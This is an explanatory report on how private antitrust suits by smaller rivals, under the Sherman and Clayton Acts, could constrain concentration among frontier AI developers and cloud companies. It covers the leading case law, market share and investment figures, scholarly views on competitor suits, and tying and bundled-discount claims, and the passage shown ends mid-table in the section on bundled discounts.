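# Antitrust Lawsuits by Smaller Rivals as a Check on Concentration in Frontier AI

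## How a rival's antitrust suit works and how the AI industry is linked

Antitrust law limits what companies may do to restrain competition or to win and keep a monopoly. In most countries, public agencies do nearly all of the enforcing. The United States also lets an injured company or person bring a private suit, and private plaintiffs file far more federal antitrust cases than the government does. Many of them are customers who believe they paid too much. Others are rivals of the company they sue, and the question here is whether these rivals could use the courts to constrain the few companies that dominate frontier AI.

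Some of those few are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest cases. Some are hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) that rent out compute, the specialised chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models.

A smaller rival might be a developer whose models or sales trail the leaders', such as the French company Mistral. It might be an independent cloud company like CoreWeave or Nebius, which rents out AI chips but sells far fewer other services than Amazon does. Or it might make an application, such as a legal research tool or a coding assistant, that runs on a larger firm's model or cloud. Application makers often compete with their own suppliers. Anthropic, for example, sells its coding tool, Claude Code, against tools that other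 companies build on its models. A very large company can also be a smaller rival in AI. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in 2026, trails the leaders in models and can sue them as a rival.

### The statutes

Almost all of these cases are brought under two federal statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 sets out the main offences, and the Clayton Act of 1914 adds others and gives private parties the right to sue.

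Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so it applies only where at least two independent parties have agreed on something. It covers a cloud company's exclusive contract with a separate developer, but not the company's decision, made alone, to favour its own models. Section 2 also applies to companies that act alone, and prohibits monopolising a market or attempting or conspiring to do so.

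Merely having a monopoly is lawful. Under the test that the Supreme Court set in United States v. Grinnell (1966), a section 2 plaintiff must prove that the defendant holds monopoly power and that it wilfully acquired or kept that power, rather than growing through a superior product, business acumen or historic accident. The rule exists because companies take risks in the hope of winning, and punishing winners would discourage the effort the law is meant to protect. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the Alcoa case (1945) that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court went further and treated the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, as part of what draws companies to innovate.

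A rival's antitrust suit cannot address some major causes of concentration in frontier AI. If a developer takes most of the market because its researchers built the best model, competitors have no claim. They also have no claim if the market is concentrated only because a frontier training run costs more than most companies can raise, since that cost is not the defendant's conduct. The rival has to point to conduct by the defendant, such as a contract that locks up a supplier or a condition that forces customers to take two products together.

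Section 4 of the Clayton Act entitles anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation to treble damages, meaning three times the proven loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. A cloud company that proves $200 million in lost profit therefore collects $600 million in damages. A defendant that wins ordinarily still pays its own legal costs. Section 16 lets a private party seek an injunction, a court order that stops or changes the conduct, even if the loss is only threatened. Section 16 may matter more than damages for reducing concentration, because an order that ends an exclusive contract opens the market to every competitor in it, while damages compensate only the company that sued.

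Section 7 of the Clayton Act also bears on AI. It prohibits acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whether they are partial stakes or full mergers.

### The market, the balance and the injury

Nearly every rival's case turns on three questions of proof, and each has its own body of law.

The relevant market is the set of products that compete closely enough to be counted together when measuring market shares. Economists usually test a proposed market by asking whether a single company controlling all of it could profitably impose a small, lasting price rise, commonly 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to products outside the market, its boundary is too narrow. The choice of boundary often decides the case. Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures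 in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Judges seldom find monopoly power where the defendant holds less than half of a market, so a monopolisation claim against Amazon over cloud services as a whole would very probably fail. (Attempted monopolisation requires less, a "dangerous probability" of success, but 26 percent is low even for that.) A plaintiff would have to persuade the court that a narrower category is a market of its own, such as clusters of chips big enough to train a frontier model.

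An application maker may want to define the market more narrowly still, as a single supplier's products. Courts rarely accept this, but there is precedent. In Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services (1992), small companies that repaired Kodak's copiers sued after Kodak stopped selling them parts. Kodak argued that it had no power over copier buyers because they could choose other brands. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial because customers who already owned an expensive Kodak machine could not easily switch, so parts and service for those machines might form their own market. Whether a company that has built its product around one AI model is similarly locked in is a question of fact. A defendant would emphasize that rewriting software to call a different model can be quick.

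The rule of reason is the test under which a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. A few agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are unlawful without any weighing. Most others, exclusive dealing among them (a contract under which one side buys from, sells to or works with the other alone), go through a sequence that the Supreme Court restated in Ohio v. American Express (2018):

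1. The plaintiff must show that the practice substantially harms competition in the relevant market. It can do so directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by proving that the defendant has market power and that the practice is of a harmful kind.
2. The defendant must then offer a pro-competitive reason. A cloud company might argue that it would never have built a data centre without a guaranteed tenant.
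3. The plaintiff must show that the defendant could have got the same benefit by some less restrictive means, for example a minimum purchase in place of full exclusivity.

When a suit challenges exclusive contracts, much of the argument at the first step is about foreclosure, the share of customers, suppliers or outlets that the contracts close to competitors. Courts have tended to want a share of roughly 30 or 40 percent before they take the harm seriously.

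The antitrust injury requirement is a particular obstacle for competitors who sue. It requires that the plaintiff's harm come from reduced competition, and it dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977). Brunswick was one of the country's two largest makers of bowling equipment and its largest operator of bowling centres. It sold equipment on credit, and when some centres defaulted, it bought them and kept them running. Three competing centres sued, arguing that acquisitions by a company of Brunswick's size threatened competition in their local markets and so violated section 7. As damages, they claimed the extra profit they would have earned if the failing centres had closed. A jury agreed.

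The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the plaintiffs' claim for damages. Even if the acquisitions were unlawful, the plaintiffs had lost money because their competitors survived, and they would have lost just as much if the failing centres had found new loans or a small buyer. Awarding damages for those losses would use the antitrust laws to compensate companies for having to compete. The Court repeated an earlier statement that these laws exist for "the protection of competition, not competitors".

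*Brunswick* concerned damages, and nine years later the U.S. Supreme Court (1986) applied the same requirement to injunctions in Cargill v. Monfort of Colorado. Monfort, a beef packer, had sued under section 16 to stop Excel, a packer that Cargill owned, from buying a third packer. It feared that the enlarged company would bid up the price of cattle and cut the price of beef until Monfort's margins disappeared. Both lower courts accepted this "price-cost squeeze" as a valid claim. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a section 16 plaintiff must show a threatened injury "of the type the antitrust laws were designed to prevent". Losing profit to a rival that lowers its prices to win business is not such an injury. Predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive others out and recover the loss later, would cause one, but Monfort had not proved it. The Court refused to bar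 competitors from challenging mergers altogether, so they can still sue if they show this kind of injury.

The same point decided a petrol case soon afterwards, in which an independent retailer, USA Petroleum, accused the oil company Arco of agreeing with its dealers on low maximum prices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief, the trial court ruled that the retailer had no antitrust injury unless the prices were predatory, and a divided appeals panel reversed. In 1990 the Supreme Court sided with Arco, holding that low prices that stay above cost do not injure competition, even if an unlawful agreement produced them.

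These cases rule out the most natural complaint a struggling AI developer could make, which is that Amazon's billions turned Anthropic into a much stronger competitor and took the developer's customers away. The bowling centres likewise argued that they would have been better off if a competitor had run short of money. The developer has a stronger claim if it can show that Amazon, having bought its stake, denied other developers chips or charged them more in order to protect Anthropic. The injury then comes from the restricted supply, which is what makes the conduct unlawful. The losses that are largest and easiest to prove often do not count, so a rival's lawyers have to draft the whole case with this distinction in mind.

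### From complaint to appeal

A suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint in a federal district court. The complaint must identify the unlawful conduct, the relevant market, the harm to competition and the plaintiff's own injury. A plaintiff that needs faster relief can also ask at this point for a preliminary injunction, which preserves existing conditions while the case proceeds. To get one, it must show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair.

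The defendant almost always responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The standard was very forgiving until 2007, when the Supreme Court raised it in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly. Telephone and internet subscribers had accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint described companies behaving alike but contained hardly any facts that pointed to an agreement, and each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its territory. The Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, not merely conceivable, and ordered the case dismissed. The majority worried that once a case passes this stage, the defendant faces such expensive demands for documents that it may settle even a weak claim.

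*Twombly* creates a problem for rivals because the facts that would make a claim plausible are often in the defendant's files. For example, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional, but the public filing is heavily redacted. GeekWire reported that the filing omits the milestone that could oblige Amazon to pay the $35 billion and the events that could cancel the obligation. A competing developer might suspect that some condition steers OpenAI's purchases or limits its dealings with others, but suspicion alone would not survive a motion to dismiss. Companies that sell shares to the public disclose far more, so the stock-market listing of one frontier developer in November 2026 has eased this problem somewhat.

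If the judge does not dismiss the complaint, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and give sworn testimony, and by the end the plaintiff must have evidence for every element it alleged. Economists hired by each side write reports on the market, the competitive effects and damages. The judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable. Losing its economist may end the plaintiff's case, since a plaintiff can rarely prove a relevant market without one.

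The next stage is summary judgment. The plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and must produce evidence from which a reasonable jury could find in its favour on every element, or the judge will decide the case without a trial. The bar is higher for alleged conspiracies. In Matsushita v. Zenith (1986), a suit by American television makers against Japanese competitors, the Supreme Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

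At trial, the plaintiff must convince the jury that each element is more likely true than not, then prove its loss with a reasonable estimate of what it would have earned without the violation. The judge trebles that amount and decides, without the jury, whether to grant an injunction. On appeal, the court of appeals reviews questions of law afresh and largely defers to findings of fact. Market definition involves both, so it is a common ground for appeal. Few suits go through both trial and appeal.

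### The four layers

The AI supply chain has roughly four layers: chips, the cloud companies that install them and rent them out, models, and the distribution channels through which customers buy access. A rival that sues has to identify the layer where competition has suffered.

At the chip layer, Nvidia is the leading designer of AI processors, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones for Nvidia and most of its competitors. Concentration is most extreme in manufacturing. Design has become more open, mainly because the hyperscalers now design their own processors. Anthropic reported using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run its Claude models, and OpenAI (2026) agreed to take two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Such orders make developers less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on a hyperscaler.

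The cloud layer has the best figures. As Haranas reported, worldwide spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year:

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

SpaceX, with xAI, held another 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic held 2 percent each. The top three together had 62 percent in 2025 and 61 percent in 2026, so newcomers have taken little of their combined share, though the order among the three is shifting. Regulators commonly measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. These shares give a total of roughly 1,360, well short of the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 federal merger guidelines. That total is a serious obstacle to pleading a monopoly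 of cloud computing. It is weaker evidence about the supply of frontier-scale compute, for which no comparable public count exists. SpaceX and Anthropic, both new to Synergy's top ten, are also AI developers, which illustrates how hard the layers are to separate.

The model layer is the most contested, at least among the leaders. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in a funding round reported by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Their relative positions change quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion, and called this a slowdown in which the company had struggled relative to OpenAI. A defendant would cite these shifts as proof of healthy competition,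 and a smaller rival suing it would reply that the lead moves among the same few companies.

Distribution has moved toward the large cloud companies. Many businesses buy access to a model through their existing cloud account, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported from Anthropic's prospectus that such sales made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. In the prospectus, Anthropic also acknowledges that these arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms, while Google and Amazon sell competing models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the same customers. OpenAI has made Amazon's cloud the only third-party cloud that can distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. For application makers and lesser-known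 developers, distribution is probably the layer to watch, because corporate buyers have more trouble finding and paying for a product that is missing from the big cloud catalogues.

### Who owns stakes in whom

Early on, each leading developer had one hyperscaler backing it. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023 and became its primary one. Both ties have since loosened, and investment now flows in several directions. Most of the money returns to the investor, because the developer promises to buy compute from it.

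| Investor and developer | Stake or investment | Promised purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% as of October 2025 | A further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*; GeekWire |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional | Two gigawatts of Trainium capacity | GeekWire; OpenAI |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Lichtenberg |
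| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Lichtenberg |

Amazon and Anthropic announced Anthropic's commitment under their ten-year agreement as more than $100 billion. The prospectus gives a firmer figure of $110 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total compute commitments at about $800 billion.

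Chip companies have also invested in Anthropic. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers of $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the public offering, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Microsoft, like Amazon, therefore has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (Lu Hanzhi, Yicai, 2026) reports that it also has a stake in Mistral. OpenAI is in turn a very large customer of Microsoft, bringing it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

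None of these holdings amounts to control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and its strategic partners hold mostly non-voting stock. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that the investors stay below control only because control would raise red flags. A stake that falls short of control can still be illegal. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated section 7 by holding 23 percent of General Motors, because the stake had helped du Pont win General Motors' orders for paint and fabric. Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic if it converted all of its loan notes into shares, and it too sells to the company it partly owns. But du Pont's shares carried votes, and the government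 brought that case, whereas a private plaintiff would have to prove an antitrust injury of its own.

Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) that the leading developers depend on the incumbents they might otherwise displace, and that the incumbents have reason to keep AI from disrupting their existing businesses. He also gave the strongest reason for caution, which is that if the law barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI, Microsoft might put the money into its own models, leaving one fewer independent developer. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the hyperscalers "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned investors that these companies may put their own need for compute, or that of other developers they have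 invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

A rival could quote that warning in a complaint, but Anthropic itself is unlikely to file one. It owes Amazon and Google more than $230 billion between them and makes nearly half its sales through cloud providers. It also rents compute from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in SpaceX's prospectus that either side can cancel that contract on ninety days' notice. A developer that sued a supplier under such a contract could lose its capacity long before a judge ruled on the motion to dismiss. Most of the companies with the best evidence of how the hyperscalers treat their customers are customers themselves, so they are less free to sue than companies that have little to do with the hyperscalers.

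## Three views of what rivals' lawsuits can do

Lawyers and economists were arguing about private antitrust suits long before frontier AI, and they have taken three main positions. Supporters see an injured rival as an enforcer who can act when a public agency will not. Advocates of regulation answer that lawsuits come late and address little of the problem, so rules set in advance or public agencies must provide most of the check on concentration. Critics of competitor suits fear that weaker companies will use the courts to slow down stronger ones.

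### Rivals as enforcers

American lawyers call a plaintiff of this kind a "private attorney general" because it enforces a public law by pursuing its own claim. Congress deliberately gave such plaintiffs an incentive to sue. During the 1890 debate on the Sherman Act, Senator John Sherman said that damages should be "commensurate with the difficulty of maintaining a private suit" against a powerful combination. Treble damages and recovery of lawyers' fees now provide that incentive. In most years between 1975 and 2006, private parties filed more than nine in ten federal antitrust cases.

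Two law professors, Robert Lande and Joshua Davis, made the most detailed case for these suits in *Benefits From Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2008), which gives several reasons why the government cannot enforce antitrust law alone. Agencies have limited budgets. They are reluctant to bring doubtful claims because one loss can spoil the record of an agency that tries only a few cases. Their lawyers often leave during big cases, which can last five to ten years, and their priorities shift with elections. A rival knows from daily business which contract terms are normal in its industry and notices when they change. It also loses money for as long as the violation continues, so it has a reason to act that officials do not.

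Lancieri (2025), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, describes private suits as partial insurance against periods of weak public enforcement. Large companies can wait for a friendly administration, and a deal completed under one is very hard to undo. American wireless carriers needed ten years and three attempts, under different administrations, to consolidate from four companies to three. Private plaintiffs, unlike public enforcers, do not change with the administration. The argument also applies to AI, where Anthropic's purchase commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, past at least two presidential elections.

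Supporters' main evidence is the money that plaintiffs have recovered. Lande and Davis assembled forty large, successful private cases that had ended since 1990. The defendants paid between $18.0 billion and $19.6 billion. Competitors were plaintiffs in six of the cases and collected $4.0 billion to $4.3 billion of that total. Almost half the money came from fifteen cases that no government action had preceded, which undercuts the common belief that private lawyers merely follow the agencies.

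Davis and Lande later added twenty cases, and in *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2013) they reported that all sixty together returned at least $33.8 billion to $35.8 billion in 2011 dollars. Competitors took part in only twelve of the cases, yet they recovered about as much as direct purchasers (customers who bought from the violator) did in forty-three.

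Microsoft, Intel, Visa and Mastercard paid nearly nine-tenths of the competitors' share, and governments had pursued all four too. Only two of the six competitor cases in the first study appear on the list of suits that no government action preceded. The figures are therefore good evidence that rivals can win billions from a dominant technology company, but weaker evidence that they can do so without government action.

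In the sixty cases, more than $17 billion of the roughly $30 billion recovered, before adjusting for inflation, came from suits whose claims fell only under the rule of reason. This finding is especially relevant to AI because courts would judge most exclusive contracts for compute or models under that rule. Michael Carrier, another law professor, had studied final judgments in rule-of-reason cases from 1999 to 2009 and found that defendants won 221 of 222. Davis and Lande replied that this method misses most of the ways in which plaintiffs succeed. When a defendant wins a motion to dismiss, the court enters a final judgment, but when the plaintiff defeats the motion, the case continues and often settles, so it isn't counted. Carrier also left out cases that juries decided. Both findings can be true, because a rival with this kind of claim will probably lose if a judge rules on it but may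 collect a great deal if the case survives long enough to worry the defendant.

Lande and Davis acknowledge that they did not choose cases at random, that they left out every failure, and that they excluded suits that ended mainly in an injunction because the value of an injunction is hard to measure. Their collection therefore shows how large a success can be, but not how often rivals succeed. It also omits most of the court orders that change a company's conduct. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours vigorous enforcement, funded the research.

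Davis and Lande also argue that these payments deter other companies. They valued the Justice Department's criminal antitrust sanctions from 1990 to 2011 at about $11.7 billion, counting each year in prison as $6 million. That is roughly a third of what defendants paid in the sixty private cases. Three Justice Department officials had already objected to an earlier version of the comparison, partly because the department's own investigations had made many of the private recoveries possible. The comparison is also hard to apply to AI, because criminal antitrust cases mostly concern secret price-fixing, which participants know is illegal. A hyperscaler that signs an exclusive contract usually has legal advice that the contract is lawful, so the threat of damages may deter it less.

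### The case for rules and public enforcement

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that antitrust damages achieve either of their two purposes, compensation and deterrence. In *Optimizing Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2010), Crane argues that compensation fails because the people who finally bear the cost are usually consumers far down the chain, too numerous and remote to find and pay. He gives the example of a medical equipment maker that uses exclusive contracts to lock out competitors and then overcharges. Distributors pass part of the higher price on to hospitals, hospitals pass on part of it again, and insurers end up paying much of the bill. If an exclusive contract raised the price of compute, developers and application makers would likewise pass part of the increase on to the businesses that use their products. An excluded cloud company that sued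 and won would collect the damages, and those businesses would get nothing.

Lawsuits fail to deter violations because they take too long. By the time a court rules, the managers who planned the violation have usually left, and the company pays for a decision its current managers did not make.

Crane (2013), in *A Skeptic's Take on Private Antitrust Enforcement*, applied these doubts to the sixty cases, in which competitors had received about $13 billion. He argued that if the law is meant to protect consumers, that money compensated the wrong victims. Davis and Lande answered that Crane relied on a single hypothetical from an unusual industry, and that victims in cases like those they studied probably kept 70 to 82 percent of each settlement after legal and administrative costs. Their reply is stronger for customers' class actions than for rivals' suits, because Crane's objection to the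 rivals' suits was that they compensated the wrong party, regardless of how much of the money the rivals kept.

Crane also warned that private suits harm public enforcement, because judges who distrust treble-damages claims narrow the law for every plaintiff, including the government. William Kovacic, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, once summed up the prevailing opinion of American-style private suits as "poison" and described courts pushing back by changing the rules on liability. Lancieri, who supports private suits, found much the same pattern across all 474 of the Supreme Court's antitrust decisions over 130 years. Almost every decision that significantly changed the law after the mid-1970s came in a private case. The private plaintiffs in *Brunswick*, *Matsushita*, *Trinko* and *Twombly* all lost, and each decision set a precedent that made later cases harder. A badly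 chosen suit against a frontier developer could likewise make a later government case harder.

Crane would keep private litigation but rebuild it around solving market power problems going forward, with less emphasis on compensation for past harm.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, also law professors, argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that several layers of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated and that the concentration is rooted in the technology itself. A company must spend enormous sums on a chip factory or a training run before it sells anything, which favours companies that are already large. A plaintiff cannot sue over scale alone, so even if a court ended every exclusive contract in the industry, large companies would keep their cost advantage.

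Their alternative draws on the law that governs railways, telephone networks and electricity. A non-discrimination rule would require a cloud company to serve competing developers on comparable terms. Structural separation would stop a company that controls one layer from running a business in another, where it would compete with its own customers. They also consider public options, such as government-provided computing capacity. Non-discrimination and separation rules bind every company in a layer from the day they take effect, and a start-up that depends on a hyperscaler can benefit from them without suing its supplier.

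Regulation can also address harms that no rival could sue over. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) includes threats to national security and resilience among the effects of concentration. A company can sue to recover its lost profits, but not over the whole country's dependence on one or two chip suppliers.

Supporters of private suits reply that companies lobby the officials who write and enforce these rules. Lancieri notes that several recent bills on digital markets would have created new offences that only public authorities could enforce. In his view, the Supreme Court had already brought the United States close to such a system by cutting private litigation over market power to a minimum, and the result was weak enforcement.

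It is also unclear how long the leaders' technical advantages will last. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, surprised the American leaders by matching or beating their models with a fraction of their resources. If newcomers can keep doing that, the case for utility-style rules is weaker at the model layer but largely unaffected for chip manufacturing and cloud computing, where a better training method does not replace a factory or a data centre.

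### Antitrust as a weapon

Baumol and Ordover (1985), in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, warned that companies that can't win customers have a strong incentive to go to court instead. For example, Chrysler opposed General Motors' plan to build small cars with Toyota in California. If the venture had been likely to raise car prices, Chrysler would have gained, because it could have raised its own prices too. It stood to lose only if the venture produced better or cheaper cars. A competitor's protest against a deal can therefore be a sign that the deal is good for buyers.

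This inference resembles the reasoning behind the antitrust injury rule. It holds for deals that might soften competition but fails when a company shuts others out. If a hyperscaler ties up the supply of chips, both the excluded developer and its customers are harmed, and a judge can learn very little from the developer's objection about whether the public gains or loses. Much of the dispute over competitor suits in AI is about which of these two situations a given contract resembles.

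A weak suit can discourage competition even if it would fail at trial. Stephen Cannon, an antitrust lawyer whom Lande and Davis quote, argued in 1986 that because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, defendants pay to settle claims they would probably defeat. Other companies see this and avoid lawful but aggressive competition that might provoke a suit. The judge and scholar Richard Posner, in a passage that appears in the Cato Institute's *Private Antitrust Enforcement* (1990), likewise complained of the antitrust laws' "increasing use to retard rather than promote competition".

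Michael Porter described the tactic from the plaintiff's side in his 1980 textbook *Competitive Strategy*. A weaker company can sue a stronger one so that the stronger one's managers, aware of legal scrutiny, hold back while the case is open. A large company can sue a small one to distract it and burden it with costs, then leave the suit dormant and revive it if the small company becomes too ambitious. The second tactic matters in AI because some of the smaller rivals belong to very large companies.

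In *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* (1991), Edward Snyder and Thomas Kauper examined private cases filed in five federal districts between 1973 and 1983 and concluded that many suits by competitors lacked merit. All of those cases began before *Cargill*, *Matsushita* and *Twombly*, which gave judges more ways to end a weak claim early, so weak claims are probably less likely to reach a jury today. Earlier work by Kauper and Snyder gives some support to private suits, finding that fewer than 20 percent of private cases filed between 1976 and 1983 followed a government case.

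Davis and Lande found evidence against misuse in their own sample. Thirty-four of the first forty cases and nineteen of the next twenty had some outside sign of merit, such as a guilty plea, a government settlement or a court ruling that let the case proceed. They doubt that an innocent company would pay $50 million to end a nuisance suit. Crane thinks they are looking at the wrong signs. But Davis and Lande also picked large successes, while Snyder and Kauper examined competitor suits in general. It is quite possible that many such suits are weak and that the few that end in very large payments are mostly sound.

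### Where the predictions differ

A person can accept parts of more than one position. Lancieri wants to let more parties sue and keep treble damages, but also wants judges to screen out weak claims early, a substantial concession to the critics. The camps still expect different things from a rival's suit in frontier AI. Of the writers above, only Narechania and Sitaraman wrote specifically about AI, so much of this table applies general arguments to AI.

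| Disputed point | Supporters of private suits | Advocates of rules and public enforcement | Critics of competitor suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law reach the conduct? | Often enough, since rule-of-reason suits have recovered billions | Only in part, because scale causes much of the concentration | Too readily, so it endangers useful investments and contracts |
| Have such suits changed markets? | Yes, through payments, deterrence and some court orders | Seldom, because money changes hands and the structure stays | Yes, often for the worse, by making strong companies cautious |
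| Are the time and money manageable? | Yes, because treble damages and fees reward persistence | No, rulings come after the market has settled | The expense is what gives a weak suit its force |
| What does discovery reveal? | Violations that agencies missed | Useful facts, but one defendant at a time | Mostly a competitor's plans, at a cost that forces settlement |
| Do regulators do better? | Not reliably, given their budgets, caution and politics | Yes, if they can set rules in advance | Usually, because they have no rival's stake in the outcome |
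| Whose interests does a suit serve? | The rival's and, in most sound cases, the public's | Chiefly the plaintiff's | The plaintiff's, often at consumers' expense |

A single settlement could seem to confirm all three views. Suppose a developer sues a hyperscaler for withholding chips, and the hyperscaler settles by giving it a large allocation at a good price. Supporters of such lawsuits could call this a victory, advocates of regulation would point out that other developers still cannot get chips, and critics would suspect that the plaintiff had wanted a discount all along. The size of the settlement would not show who was right. It would be more useful to know whether the hyperscaler then offered better terms to developers that had never sued.

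## Cloud companies that bundle or withhold computing power

A hyperscaler that sells its own models could use its compute against a competing developer. It could rent chips only to customers who also take its model (tying), discount compute for customers who take both (bundled discounting), or stop renting to the developer (refusal to deal). American courts apply a different test to each practice, and a plaintiff has some freedom to choose which one to allege.

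### Tying a model to compute

Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. The leading case is Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde (1984). A hospital near New Orleans let only one firm of anaesthetists work in its operating rooms, so a patient who had surgery there had to accept that firm. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist whom the hospital had refused to admit to its staff, sued. A plaintiff in such a case has to prove four things:

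1. The two products are separate, meaning that enough customers want to buy them separately for sellers to offer them that way.
2. The seller makes buyers take the second product in order to get the first.
3. The seller has enough market power over the first product to force this on buyers.
4. The tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the second product.

Hyde showed that the products were separate, because patients and surgeons often chose an anaesthetist themselves. But the claim failed because about 70 percent of the patients who lived in the parish went to other hospitals, and the Supreme Court held that the remaining 30 percent was too small a share to give the hospital market power. When a plaintiff does prove all four elements, courts condemn the tie without a full rule-of-reason analysis, although four of the nine justices in Hyde's case wanted to end this practice.

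Amazon's 26 percent of cloud spending is less than the hospital's 30 percent share, so a tying claim, like a monopolisation claim, would need a narrower market than cloud computing as a whole. The plaintiff would also need evidence that the defendant held much more than 30 percent of that market.

Compute and models would probably count as separate products, since many businesses rent compute without buying a model. It would be harder to prove that a cloud company had made buying one a condition of getting the other, because the large cloud companies also sell competitors' models, and a customer who rents chips can run any openly available model on them. During a shortage, though, a provider could tie the two without a written condition by giving scarce chips first to customers who also use its model. The plaintiff would then need customers willing to testify that they took the model to get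 the chips.

The plaintiff might also have to prove its claim under a full rule-of-reason analysis instead of relying on the short cut. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required that analysis for platform software, meaning software such as Windows on which other companies' programs run. The court was reviewing a trial judge's finding that Microsoft had illegally tied its Internet Explorer browser to Windows. Under the *Jefferson Parish* test, judges look at whether customers have been buying the two products separately. The appeals court thought this unfair to the first company to combine two products, because its customers have always bought them separately and may prefer the combination. The government dropped the tying claim rather than try to prove it under the new test.

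A hyperscaler would argue that its cloud service is a platform like Windows, and that adding a model to it is like adding a browser. A rival would answer that renting out chips by the hour is closer to renting out buildings. The court in the 2001 Microsoft case limited its ruling to platform software, so a judge in an AI case could accept either argument.

Google recently defeated a tying claim over services that developers buy much as they buy access to an AI model. Dream Big Media, a digital advertising business, and other companies said that Google forced them to buy its Places tools after they had bought its tools for putting maps on their websites, though they preferred competing Places tools. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Defeats Appeal of GPS Navigation Market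 Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later judges. But the Ninth Circuit would probably hear any appeal in a suit against Amazon, Microsoft or Google, since all three have their headquarters there.

Section 3 of the Clayton Act does not apply to the terms on which a company rents out compute over the internet, because it covers only goods and the rental is a service. The section prohibits ties and exclusive contracts whose effect "may be to substantially lessen competition", which is less than a plaintiff must prove under the Sherman Act. A competitor could use section 3 if Nvidia sold chips on condition that the buyer also took its networking equipment, but would have to rely on the Sherman Act if Amazon rented out the same chips on condition that the customer used its Nova models.

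### Bundled discounts

A discount can have almost the same effect as a tie without forcing the customer to buy anything. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company sells a customer $100 million of compute, offers a model service for $10 million, and takes $20 million off the bill if the customer buys both.

| | Compute only | Compute and the provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $100 million | $100 million |
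| Model service | none | $10 million |
| Discount | none | –$20 million |
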